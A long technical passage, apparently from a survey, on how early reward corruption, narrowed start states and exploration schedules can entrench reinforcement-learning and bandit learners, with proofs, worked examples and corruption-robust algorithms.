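Agarwal and colleagues show that some condition on coverage is necessary by constructing a chain of H + 2 states. In each state, one of four actions leads a step forward and the other three lead a step back. Episodes start at the near end, and the only reward is at the far end. Suppose the policy gives every action a positive probability but gives the forward action less than 1/4 in every state. Backward moves are then more than three times as likely as forward ones, so each state is visited at most about a third as often as the one before it, and the chance of being at the far end shrinks roughly as (1/3)^H.

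Agarwal and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) on sufficiently long chains, while the policy's value falls short of the best by about (H + 1)/8. Their conditions require H to be at least 562, where the gradient is below 10⁻⁶⁷ and the policy earns at least 70 fewer units of discounted reward than the best policy. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either.

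The gradient is also near zero at the optimum, so a near-zero gradient is poor evidence that training has finished. The result concerns exact gradients. A learner that estimates its gradient from sampled episodes would almost always get exactly zero, because it would almost never reach the reward. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods which deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

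### How layout does the same work

In the corridor, the learner's chance of reaching the better goal first depends on both the layout and its existing preferences. If it steps left r times as often as right, its chance from cell k is (rᵏ − 1)/(r⁶ − 1). If it still steps left and right equally often, the chance is k/6. The table compares this layout with some alternatives.

| Start and layout | Learner moving at random | Learner that prefers left (r = 19) |
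|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, any step left ends the episode | 1 in 32 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Cell 1, only the goals end the episode | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Cell 1, four-step time limit | never | never |
| Cell 5, only the goals end the episode | 5 in 6 | 1 in 19 |

Ending the episode at every mistake greatly affects a learner without preferences but has little effect on one that already heads left. A time limit shorter than the path makes exploration useless. If a designer uses a four-step limit early in training, perhaps to save computing time, the learner can only find the near goal. By the time the designer lifts the limit, the learner is already in the right-hand column. This corridor is a poor layout even without the limit, since a fresh learner reaches the near goal first five times out of six.

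Miani, Parton and Romito (2021) used two test tasks in *Curious Explorer* that differ in the effect of a mistake. In the first, a version of the chain, a wrong move sends the agent back a step. In the second, a combination lock, two of the four actions at each step lead onto a path with no reward and no way back. At a depth of 20, a random policy avoids that path about once in two million episodes.

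A learner can get stuck at a nearby goal even when its mistakes are reversible. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) placed a reward of 5 ten steps from the start of a four-room maze and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. They gave the learner a bonus for trying actions it had seldom taken. When the bonus was too small, the learner became "trapped" at the near goal and was unlikely to explore new areas. When it was very large, the learner practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had shrunk. If we ignore the maze's random slips, the far goal is worth more only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.906, because γ⁷ must exceed one half.

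### Narrowing the starts and then restoring them

Suppose the corridor task normally starts episodes in all five cells equally often, but someone confines the starts to cell 1 for the first thousand episodes. By the time the normal starts return, the learner has almost certainly settled on the near goal. It correctly values moving left from cell 1 at 0.5. It has tried moving right from there about 50 times and usually walked straight back, so it values that move at about 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, although moving right is worth 0.66 with the best continuation. It has hardly any experience in cells 4 and 5.

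If ε is still 0.1, the stored values are only a temporary problem. Each cell is again the starting state for one episode in five, and the learner tries going right in at least one of 20 such starts on average. Once it has learned to go right from cell 5, a single exploratory step right from cell 4 is enough to discover that right is better there too, and the same process repeats for each cell back to cell 1. By a rough count, this takes at most a few thousand episodes with a learning rate of 0.1.

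If ε has meanwhile fallen to zero, restoring the starts returns the learner to neglected states without making it try neglected actions. In cell 5, both ratings are probably still zero, so a learner that breaks ties at random may soon step right, find the goal and keep going there. But in cell 1, the learner compares 0.5 with 0.405 and is stuck like the greedy learner in the two-route example, losing about 0.16 in every episode that starts there.

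Designers can force those trials by choosing both the first state and the first action at random, which is called exploring starts. This supplies the repeated trials that Q-learning needs to converge, but it is not always enough for Monte Carlo learning, which updates values from the total reward of whole episodes. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (2026) gives counterexamples and a repair, in which rarer first actions get proportionally larger learning rates. The repair requires knowing how likely each first action was in the given state, but not how likely the state was. In chess, that means tracking probabilities over about ten legal moves instead of about 10⁴⁵ positions.

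Policy gradient learners often have no separate ε, so their exploration fades as the policy becomes more certain. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites an earlier proof that such a learner can stay near a poor policy for a number of updates inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability, even with exact gradients. If a period of narrow starts cuts that probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the minimum delay grows 500-fold. The same action probabilities determine both what the learner prefers and how much it explores, so a designer cannot restore exploration without changing the preferences.

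Whether a standard policy gradient method eventually reaches the optimum depends on the total amount of updating each state receives. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the method reaches it if training starts in every state with some positive probability, but left open whether this condition is necessary. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, showed that the condition cannot simply be dropped for all tasks. They also found the exact requirement for guaranteeing the optimum, which concerns the learning rate multiplied by the weight a state receives in each update. The sum of these products over all of training must be infinite for every state.

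Temporarily narrowing the starting states removes only a finite part of each state's sum of updates. If starts later cover every state with fixed probabilities and the learning rate stays constant, the rest of the sum is still infinite, and the policy converges to the optimum. If the learning rate has been falling so fast that the remaining updates add up to a finite amount, convergence is no longer guaranteed. The theorem also assumes exact action values. A learner that estimates them from experience must also keep trying every action in every state, which the greedy corridor learner does not do. Convergence can also be very slow. In their hardest planning tests, Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that meeting the condition was not enough for convergence in a reasonable time, and they recommend letting each state's total grow in proportion to the length of training.

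### A mismatch that does no lasting harm

Many policy gradient programs weight states incorrectly throughout training but still work. In theory, a visit at step t should count γ^t times as much as a visit at the start, but common implementations sample all visits equally. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that the incorrectly weighted updates still converge to the optimal value when the policy is a table of action probabilities. Their proof uses Laroche and Tachet des Combes's condition that each state's update weights sum to infinity over training. The condition holds because every state keeps at least some minimum share of the updates.

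The incorrect weighting can even be faster. Wang and colleagues compare the two weightings by dividing each state's share of visits under the optimal policy by its share in practice, then averaging this ratio over all states. The incorrect weighting has the smaller error late in training if the average is below one, and the larger error if it is above one. They also prove that, beyond the tabular setting, the difference between the two update directions shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ, although this does not guarantee that a neural network finds the best policy.

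These results do not show that narrowing the starting states is harmless. Wang and colleagues assume that episodes start in every non-terminal state with positive probability, so the learner gives some states too little weight but keeps visiting all of them. Confining all starts to one cell breaks that assumption.

### Choosing starts to help the learner

A restart distribution is a set of starting-state probabilities that the designer chooses for training, while still judging the policy from the task's usual starts. With a tabular policy, adding starts does not change the goal, because one policy is optimal from every state. A neural network with limited capacity may have to trade accuracy in one state against accuracy in another. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that even a policy that maximises the average return over the chosen starts need not be optimal from every state. Extra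 starts can therefore shift a network's errors towards the states the task uses.

Jordan and colleagues tested restarts in their four-room maze by starting episodes more often in states the learner had visited less. They excluded states it had never reached, so it still had to discover those. Over 100 runs, this improved the policy across more of the maze than the novelty bonus alone, and did about as well as uniform starts. The learner also spent more time in the far room. None of the methods came close to the optimal values everywhere, and Jordan and colleagues suspect this was partly because the learning rate never decreased.

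Robot designers can construct useful starting states directly. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) started simulated robot arms in four kinds of situation: reaching for an object, close to it, holding it, and with the object nearly in its final position. They report that performance soon stops improving when training starts from a narrow range of states, while the varied starts let PPO, a standard policy gradient method, solve long assembly tasks without demonstrations. The learner could ignore starts it did not need, and in one task it flipped a drawer and pushed it into a cabinet without ever getting a stable grip on it. The method requires a simulator that can place objects at will, and the user must specify the target object, its goal positions and the workspace. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) adds that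 designers must also decide how often to use each start, and favours those from which the learner sometimes succeeds.

Curious Explorer, the method of Miani and colleagues, requires much less, only the ability to end an episode and begin again from the task's usual start. It first runs a random policy and records which states that policy rarely visits. It then ignores the task's reward and trains a new policy to reach those states by giving a reward of 1 in each. The next round starts half its episodes from the usual start and half from states that the latest exploring policy reaches. After several rounds, the designer trains on the real task from the wider set of starts. Miani and colleagues prove a limit on how often any policy, including the optimal one, could visit the states that remain poorly explored, but they give no explicit bound on D itself.

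They tested the method on the chain and the combination lock with two policy gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and the more advanced TRPO, averaging results over 10 runs. At a depth of 5, where exploration is easy, the method didn't help. At a depth of 10, it helped both algorithms, though it helped REINFORCE only moderately on the chain. At a depth of 20, it greatly improved TRPO, but REINFORCE got no reward with or without it. A wider start distribution still depends on an algorithm that can find the neglected states and learn from them.

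In *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues restart the learner from states stored from its earlier experience, which requires a simulator that can return to them. In their hardest test, a simulated arm had to throw a ball into a goal region. One version of the method stored the highest-scoring episodes and took 10 per cent of all training steps from restarts inside them. Tavakoli and colleagues counted only runs that had hit the goal by chance in the first 50,000 steps, as roughly one in ten did. All 42 runs with this method learned to score on just under half of their throws, while 80 per cent of ordinary runs learned nothing useful. The experiment shows that restarts help a learner exploit a rare success, but it doesn't show that they help produce the first one.

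This kind of memory could also prolong the effect of an early manipulation, because it replaces a stored episode only when a new one scores higher. If an early bonus inflates some scores and the designer then removes it without clearing the memory, later episodes may never score high enough to replace the inflated ones, and the learner would keep restarting near where the bonus used to be. Tavakoli and colleagues describe a related problem that occurs without manipulation, in which episodes with an easy goal fill the memory and crowd out harder ones. They limit it by capping how many stored episodes can descend from the same original start, but this cap does not correct an inflated score.

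## Proofs that some learners never recover and others do

Early bonuses and narrow starts can set a learner back for a very long time, and for some simple learners, proofs show whether they ever recover. Most of these proofs concern bandits, problems with a single state and several actions. Researchers call the actions arms, after the levers of slot machines, and say that a learner pulls the arm it chooses. Each arm gives rewards with a fixed average, called its mean. The learner tries to find the arm with the highest mean while losing as little reward as possible along the way.

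### A learner that discards arms

Active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, pulls the arms in rotation and records the average reward of each. After n pulls of an arm, its true mean very probably lies within a certain width of its recorded average. We can take this width to be √(ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds. When one arm's average exceeds another's by more than the sum of their widths, the learner permanently discards the lower arm. Once only one arm is left, the learner pulls it in every remaining round.

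Suppose one arm has a mean reward of 0.8 and the other 0.5, and T is 100,000, so ln T is about 11.5. Without interference, the averages differ by about 0.3. The learner discards the worse arm once 2√(11.5/n) falls below 0.3, which takes 512 pulls of each arm. It loses 0.3 on each of its 512 pulls of the worse arm, or about 154 units of reward in total, and loses nothing after that.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) points out that an attacker can make this learner discard the best arm by corrupting only the first O(log T) rounds. If the attacker makes the better arm return 0, its average falls 0.5 below the other arm's, and the learner discards it after 185 pulls of each. Even if the attacker then stops interfering, the learner pulls the worse arm in each of the remaining 99,630 rounds and loses 0.3 each time, for a further loss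 of nearly 30,000. The attacker only had to withhold about 0.8 × 185 = 148 units of reward. If T were 10 billion, the attack would take 369 pulls of each arm, and the learner would lose 3 billion.

If the attacker stops just before the learner discards the better arm, that arm's average starts to rise. The learner still discards the worse arm, but later than it would have without an attack. The table gives the results for average rewards, ignoring chance variation.

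| Attack ends after | Arm the learner discards | Pulls of each arm before that | Total loss by round 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Worse | 512 | 154 |
| 100 pulls of the better arm | Worse | 972 | 292 |
| 184 pulls of the better arm | Worse | 1,310 | 393 |
| 185 pulls of the better arm | Better | 185 | about 29,900 |

One more corrupted reward raises the loss from 393 to about 29,900, because the learner never updates its record of an arm it has discarded. In a real run, random rewards would make the threshold less exact, but the learner would still end up with one arm or the other.

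Lykouris and colleagues give click fraud as a practical example. A bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so the advertising system estimates that the advertisement earns little. As in the two-route example, the lasting damage comes from underestimating the better option.

### A learner that keeps every arm

An upper-confidence-bound learner never discards an arm. In round t, it pulls the arm with the highest index, which is

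average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with every pull and grows slowly while the learner neglects the arm, so the learner eventually tries every arm again.

This learner recovers quickly if the attacker sets only the better arm's rewards to 0. By round 370 it has pulled that arm only about 25 times, because the arm's index dropped early. After the attack stops, a few normal rewards raise the index, and the learner soon settles on the better arm.

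An attacker can do much more damage by making both arms return 0 for the first 370 rounds. This keeps the two indices level, so the learner pulls each arm 185 times. The attacker then stops altering the worse arm's rewards, and withholds the better arm's reward once or twice more if the learner tries that arm first. The worse arm's average climbs towards 0.5, and the learner stays with it. The better arm's average is still 0, so the learner retries it only when √(2 ln t / 185) reaches 0.5, which happens when ln t is about 23.1, near round 11 billion.

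In a run of 100,000 rounds, this learner also loses nearly 30,000. The two failures differ only over many billions of rounds, when the learner that keeps every arm finds the better one and its regret levels off.

Because the learner's choices are predictable, an attacker could instead corrupt the reward only each time the learner retries the better arm. This takes fewer than 90 corruptions over 100,000 rounds, but the attacker must continue for as long as the learner runs.

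### Learners designed to withstand corruption

Widening its intervals can protect active arm elimination. If an attacker changes an arm's rewards by at most C in total, the attack shifts the arm's average after n pulls by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the width and prove that the learner then very probably never discards the best arm. With C = 148, the attack in the example fails, and the learner discards the worse arm after about 2,640 pulls of each, for a total loss of about 790. However, even when nobody attacks, the learner with wider intervals needs about 2,000 pulls of each arm instead of 512. The designer also has to know C in advance.

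Their main algorithm, the multi-layer race, does not need the value of C. It keeps about log₂ T copies of active arm elimination, or 17 when T is 100,000, and runs one copy per round. It chooses the first with a probability of about 1/2, the next with 1/4, the next with 1/8 and so on. Copies that are seldom chosen learn slowly, but they receive few corrupted rewards. When a slow copy discards an arm, every faster copy must discard it too.

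Suppose the attacker again makes the better arm pay 0 until the fastest copy discards it. This now takes about 740 rounds, since that copy runs in only half of them. By then the next copy has pulled the better arm about 92 times, too few to discard it. Once the attack ends, the better arm's average in this copy recovers. By about round 7,500, this copy discards the worse arm and also removes it from the fastest copy, which then has no arms left. After that, whenever the fastest copy is due to run, the algorithm uses the better arm from the next copy. The total loss is a little over 2,000 instead of nearly 30,000. The real algorithm adds a further margin to each interval, which makes it somewhat slower. To defeat the second copy as well, the attacker would have to attack for twice as long, so the damage grows roughly in proportion to the attack.

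Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, designed a simpler algorithm called BARBAR that never discards an arm. It divides training into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. At the end of each epoch, it uses only that epoch's rewards to estimate how far each arm falls short of the best one. In the next epoch, it pulls each arm a number of times inversely proportional to the square of this shortfall, so an arm that looked bad still gets some pulls in every epoch. Corrupted rewards drop out of the averages after one epoch, and the proof's bound on their remaining influence shrinks eightfold with each further epoch.

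With K arms, corruption adds a term of order K × C to BARBAR's regret. The corresponding term in the guarantee for the multi-layer race is larger by a factor of 1/Δ and two logarithms, where Δ is the gap between the means of the best arm and a worse one. An attacker can manipulate the length of BARBAR's epochs, so *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) fixes their growth in advance, which reduces the corruption term from K × C to C.

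These guarantees describe growth rates and can be uninformative about a short run. For two arms and 99 per cent confidence, the constants in BARBAR's proof make the first epoch last about 21,000 rounds, so in a run of 100,000 rounds the algorithm would get no further than its third epoch.

### Why robustness has a price

Lykouris and colleagues also prove a limit on all such designs. If a learner's regret grows only with ln T on every uncorrupted problem with two arms, then on some corrupted problem its regret is, with at least a fixed probability, at least proportional to C.

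To keep its regret that low, the learner can pull the arm that looks worse only about (ln T)/Δ² times in the whole run, so there must be a long stretch of rounds in which it pulls that arm only a few times. In the proof, the attacker corrupts all the rounds before that stretch to make the better arm look worse, and the learner then rarely pulls it during the stretch. The learner is vulnerable because of what makes it efficient on clean data, where it earns more reward by rarely rechecking arms that look bad.

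A learner can avoid this by rechecking more often. Exp3 does this and is designed for rewards that an adversary may choose freely, but its guaranteed regret grows with √T even when the rewards are clean. A designer who expects little or no corruption may reasonably prefer a loss proportional to C.

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) presents a policy gradient method built to resist corruption that reaches both limits. Its regret grows with ln T when there is no corruption and in proportion to C when there is. Ordinary policy gradient methods lack this protection, and some can fail permanently even without an attacker.

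### Two ways to update a policy

A softmax policy gives each action a a number θ(a) and chooses the action with probability

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ(b)) over all actions b)

After taking action a and receiving reward r, the plain softmax policy gradient makes two changes:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η (1 − π(a)) r

θ(b) ← θ(b) − η π(b) r, for every other action b

Here η is the learning rate. The natural policy gradient makes a single change:

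θ(a) ← θ(a) + η r / π(a)

Dividing by π(a) gives rarely chosen actions a larger update to make up for their rarity. On average, each action's number therefore rises in proportion to its true reward.

If the learner knew every action's true reward and could use exact gradients, the natural version's shortfall from the best policy would shrink exponentially with the number of updates t, while the plain version's would shrink only as 1/t. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that when the learner has to sample its own actions, the natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on any given action, including the worst. The plain version still converges in probability to the best policy, meaning that the chance that it is noticeably worse than the best policy falls to zero. The proofs assume that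 all rewards are positive and that each action always gives the same reward.

In the two-route example, route A pays 0.5, route B pays 1, the learner starts with equal probabilities, and η is 1. Each time the natural policy gradient samples A, the number for A rises by at least 0.5, even though A is the worse route, and the learner becomes more likely to take A again. The probability that it takes A in every episode is about 24 per cent. After 100 consecutive episodes on A, its chance of trying B in the next episode is below one in 10²². The plain version multiplies each increase by 1 − π(A), so its updates shrink as π(A) approaches 1. After the same 100 episodes, a learner using the plain version would still try B about 1 per cent of the time.

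### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues measure this difference with the committal rate. Suppose the learner is made to take the same action a at every update, whatever its policy would have chosen. The committal rate for a is then the supremum of the values of α for which t^α × (1 − π(a)) stays bounded as the number of updates t grows. A rate of 1 means the total probability of the other actions falls roughly as 1/t. The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1, and the natural policy gradient has an infinite one.

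The boundary lies at 1 because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the chance of trying something else falls as 1/t, the learner is certain to try something else eventually. If it falls faster, say as 1/t², the chances add up to a finite number, and the learner may repeat one action forever. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. This condition is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a committal rate of 0 and learns nothing.

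They also prove a trade-off between speed and certainty. It applies to algorithms that commit to the best action and to at least one worse action at the same rate, and for which sampling the best action every time is the surest way to raise its probability. Such an algorithm can be certain to reach the best policy, or it can have a chance of settling on a single action faster than 1/t, but not both. Achieving both would require outside information. For example, the natural policy gradient becomes both fast and certain if the designer subtracts from every reward a number between the best action's reward and the second best's, but the designer would have to know where that gap lies.

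Real rewards usually vary, and later proofs cover this case. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the plain softmax gradient converges with noisy rewards if the constant learning rate is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that with any constant learning rate, the learner reaches the best action with probability 1 if no two actions have the same mean reward.

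One step of that proof explains why the learner cannot repeat a single action forever. Suppose that from some point on it took only action A. It would then have taken the other actions only finitely often, so the probabilities it gave them must add up to a finite total over all of training. Each update to θ(A) is proportional to the total probability of the other actions at that step, so the updates to θ(A) would also add up to a finite amount. But if θ(A) and the θ values of the other actions all stay bounded, every action keeps at least some fixed minimum probability. The learner would then keep trying the other actions, which contradicts the assumption.

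The theorem holds from any starting policy. So if an early manipulation leaves behind a bad policy with finite numbers, the learner will still find the best action once the manipulation stops. This applies only to bandits with one number per action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute their numbers from features of the actions, if the features meet certain conditions. Neither proof covers neural networks.

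### Certain recovery can still be slow

In the simulations in *Small steps no more*, a learner chose among four actions for a million steps, with ten runs at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, all the runs converged quickly. One run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best policy at the end. The theorem implies that these runs will eventually recover, but it gives no useful limit on how long that will take.

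Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, showed how regret over T rounds depends on the learning rate η when there are two arms. If η is slightly below the gap between the two means, regret grows with ln T. If η is slightly above the gap, regret on some problems grows roughly as T^(1 − gap/η), which gives √T when η is twice the gap. The designer would therefore need to know the gap to set η just below it, but the gap is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

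They also ran 10,000 trials with two arms whose rewards were always +1 or −1, with means of 0.1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of runs that had lost more reward than a learner choosing at random would have.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Equal to the gap | 2.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Twice the gap | 7.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
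| Five times the gap | 19.9 | 17.6 | 15.5 |

The percentages fall over time at every learning rate, as expected if failed runs eventually recover. They fall more than tenfold at the lowest rate but by less than a quarter at the highest. Nobody interfered with these runs. In the failed ones, the better arm by chance gave enough bad rewards early on to make the learner neglect it.

A learner can be unlucky even more easily when there are more arms. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a smooth approximation of the plain softmax gradient on a problem with two nearly equal good arms and many bad ones. While the learner is abandoning the bad arms, the probabilities of both good arms rise quickly, and random noise in the rewards determines which one gets ahead. By the time the bad arms no longer matter, one good arm has nearly all the probability,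 and it may be the slightly worse one. Lattimore proves that the expected regret then grows in proportion to the length of the run unless the learning rate is as small as the square of the gap between the two good arms. This is compatible with eventual recovery, because the number of arms in the construction has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length.

### How a baseline changes the outcome

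Most policy gradient programs subtract a baseline b from the reward before each update. In the natural policy gradient, the chosen action's number then changes by η(r − b)/π(a). Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, and people usually do it to make the updates less noisy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline can also determine whether the learner ever finds the best action.

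If the baseline is low, r − b is positive for most actions, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is high, r − b is usually negative, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat its last action and keeps trying alternatives.

One experiment tested a low baseline of −1 on two arms that always give rewards of 1 and 0, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The natural policy gradient settled on the arm with reward 0 in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs as the learning rate increased. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, choosing either arm makes the better arm more likely, so the learner cannot fail in this way.

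Noise alone does not explain the difference. Every policy has a baseline that minimises the noise, and raising or lowering it by the same amount adds the same noise. Yet on the two-armed problem, lowering it by more than 1 makes permanent failure possible, while raising it by any amount less than 1 still lets the learner converge to the better arm. Chung and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, on which the least noisy baseline can leave the learner stuck on the second-best action. A noisier baseline, set between 0.7 and 1, always leads to the best action.

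The usual baseline is the policy's own expected reward, or value. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline and a suitable learning rate, the natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, even when rewards are noisy. When the policy takes one action almost every time, its expected reward is almost equal to that action's reward, so r − b is close to zero and the policy becomes certain more slowly, with the committal rate falling from infinity to 1.

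Recovery can again be slow. One simulation had 20 actions with very noisy rewards. The best action had a mean reward of about 0.97, but the learner started with an 88 per cent preference for one with a mean of about 0.95. It took about 8 million updates to move to the best action and lost roughly 160,000 units of reward in the process.

The theorem also covers problems with many states, under two conditions that an early manipulation could break. First, episodes must be able to start in every state, which is impossible if the manipulation narrows the starting states. Second, the baseline must be the policy's true value, which real programs have to estimate. If early penalties push that estimate too low and then stop, ordinary rewards will exceed the baseline until the estimate recovers, and the learner will commit to whichever actions it happens to try in the meantime. These papers include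 no test of this, but it follows from how a low baseline works.

Chung and colleagues tested baselines in a maze with four rooms. The learner started in one room, the two adjacent rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. Over 50 runs at each setting, learners with lower baselines stopped exploring sooner and tended to get stuck on worse policies. Learners with the lowest baseline did not reach any goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to better policies, though not quite the best one. The researchers calculated the action values exactly for every update, so these failures did not come from errors in the learner's estimates.

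### Forcing the learner to explore

A learner can also avoid permanent failure by choosing some of its actions with a different rule from the policy it is training. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the learner keeps choosing every action with high enough probability. Specifically, t × ε_t² must grow without limit, where ε_t is the smallest probability of any action at step t. The learner also has to correct each update for the probability with which it actually chose the action.

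A constant ε meets this condition, as does one that shrinks as t^(−0.4), but one that shrinks by 1 per cent per episode does not. The condition concerns only the long run, so a manipulation that lasts for a limited number of steps and leaves the exploration schedule alone cannot make the schedule violate it. This suggests that a learner with a suitable schedule would recover from any such manipulation of its rewards, though possibly very slowly.

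### Adding a manipulator, and running several learners

The proofs that policy gradients can fail involve no attacker, only chance. The idea that a manipulator could make this failure more likely is an inference, but the calculations behind the proofs support it. Suppose someone closes route B for the first five episodes of the two-route example, so that the learner has to take A. The natural policy gradient then starts the sixth episode with a strong preference for A, and the probability that it never tries B rises from 24 to 92 per cent.

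For the arms with rewards of 1 and 0, a formula from Chung and colleagues gives a minimum probability that the learner picks the worthless arm forever, depending on its starting policy. With a baseline of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this probability is at least about 1 per cent if the learner starts with a 27 per cent chance of choosing the better arm. If an early manipulation has cut that chance to 5 per cent, the probability is at least about 60 per cent.

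The plain softmax gradient recovers from the same treatment. Even if route B stays closed for 100 episodes, the learner has about an even chance of trying it within the next 100. The delay is about as long as the manipulation, and each visit to B makes further visits more likely.

When failures come from chance, running several learners helps. Mei and colleagues prove that the best of several independent natural policy gradient runs converges exponentially fast to the best action with high probability, and that the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. They also use the theory to explain why engineers often have to train popular methods such as PPO, which derive from the natural policy gradient, with several random seeds. This explanation is only partial, because PPO normally uses an estimated value as its baseline, and an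 accurate value baseline removes the failure in their theorem.

Several runs with separate random seeds offer little protection when they all train in the same altered environment, because their failures are then not independent. In the two-route example, the chance that none of four runs ever tries B is about one in 290. If the same manipulation closes B for the first five episodes of all four runs, that chance rises to 71 per cent.

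## Experiments in which an attacker corrupts training

The effect of closing one route for five episodes can be calculated because the task is so small. For larger tasks, researchers would have to test for entrenchment by running an attack that stops after the first episodes. None of the experiments below does quite that, because their designers mostly wanted to know whether an attack works while it lasts. They attacked either a learner that had already mastered its task or one still learning, from the first episode to the last. The closest is a side test in which the attacker could alter only a limited number of rewards and probably reached that limit early.

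Researchers were slow to study attacks on training. In *The Faults in Our π∗s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) list three such attacks on deep reinforcement learning, two that altered the learner's observations and one that altered its rewards. They also note that exploration keeps changing the data a learner collects, so a shift in the data is a poorer sign of tampering than in other kinds of machine learning.

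### Attacks on learners that already knew the task

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained deep Q-networks on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Once a network's scores were close to their best, an attacker began making tiny changes to the pixels of some frames, calculated to make the network choose a different action. The attacker did not change the games or their scoring. When the attacker altered each frame with a probability of 20 or 40 per cent, scores fell and then recovered. At 80 and 100 per cent, they did not recover before the experiment ended.

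The attacker never stopped altering frames, so recovery here means that the learner came to play well despite them. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the learner began to recover once the replay buffer held enough altered frames for the network to learn from them.

They also tested the resulting policies on clean frames, with no further training. Policies from the 20 and 40 per cent attacks played almost as well as the original, but those from the heavier attacks played far worse. Heavy attacks therefore damaged the policy itself, but the researchers did not test whether further training on clean frames would repair it.

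Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, found the same split on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. These attacks also began after training had converged. According to their analysis, the learner can recover only up to an attack probability of 50 per cent, beyond which altered experience outnumbers clean experience. The results are consistent with this limit, but equally consistent with any other between 40 and 80 per cent.

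In the heavily attacked CartPole runs, performance peaked briefly before it collapsed. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the peaks to clean experience left in the replay buffer, and the effect vanished about 50,000 steps into the attack, which is how long the learner takes to overwrite the whole buffer. Altered experience from an early manipulation would remain in the buffer just as long. If an attacker filled the buffer with altered experience and then left, half of it would remain after 25,000 clean steps, and replacing all of it would take 50,000, half of the 100,000 steps for which the learners in this study trained.

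### Reversed rewards and the benefit of exploring little

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, attacked the rewards instead. They generated 50 grids of 20 by 20 cells, with obstacles and with goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1 placed 20 to 25 steps from the start. Ordinary steps gave a reward of 0. The learner used SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action it takes next rather than the highest-valued action. From episode 1,000, when the learner already had a policy for reaching a goal, an attacker reversed the sign of the goal's reward with a fixed probability each time the learner arrived.

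With an attack probability of 0.3, performance collapsed within a few episodes at every exploration rate. Learners with a low ε then partly recovered, but those that used Boltzmann exploration did not recover at all. At attack probabilities above 0.4, every learned policy failed.

When an attacker reverses each reward with a probability of 0.3, the damage comes from runs of reversed rewards. The average reward at a goal is still positive, at 0.4 times its true value, and the best goal is still the best. But with the learning rate of 0.125, the value of the last step into a goal worth 1 fluctuates around 0.4, and three reversed rewards in a row can take it from 0.4 to −0.06. Actions that lead nowhere have values of about zero and now look better. Three reversals in a row occur about once in 50 visits. With an attack probability of 0.4, two in a row are enough, and they occur about once in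 nine visits. Majadas and colleagues likewise found consecutive attacks the most harmful. An attacker who reversed 70 per cent of the rewards destroyed the learned policies with fewer than 400 reversals, and one who reversed all of them needed only about half as many.

They attribute the resilience of learners that explore little to how often these learners reach a goal. At an attack probability of 0.3, most of the rewards collected there are still positive, and these partly correct the corrupted values. A learner that often moves at random reaches a goal less often, so it collects fewer of these positive rewards.

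This explanation depends on two features of the experiment that an early manipulation would lack. First, the learners had 1,000 clean episodes to find a good path before the attack, so exploring little preserved a good policy. If the attack came first, exploring little would preserve whatever the attack taught. Second, the attacker left most rewards intact, so visits to the goal helped on average. Each visit would do harm if the attacker reversed every early reward.

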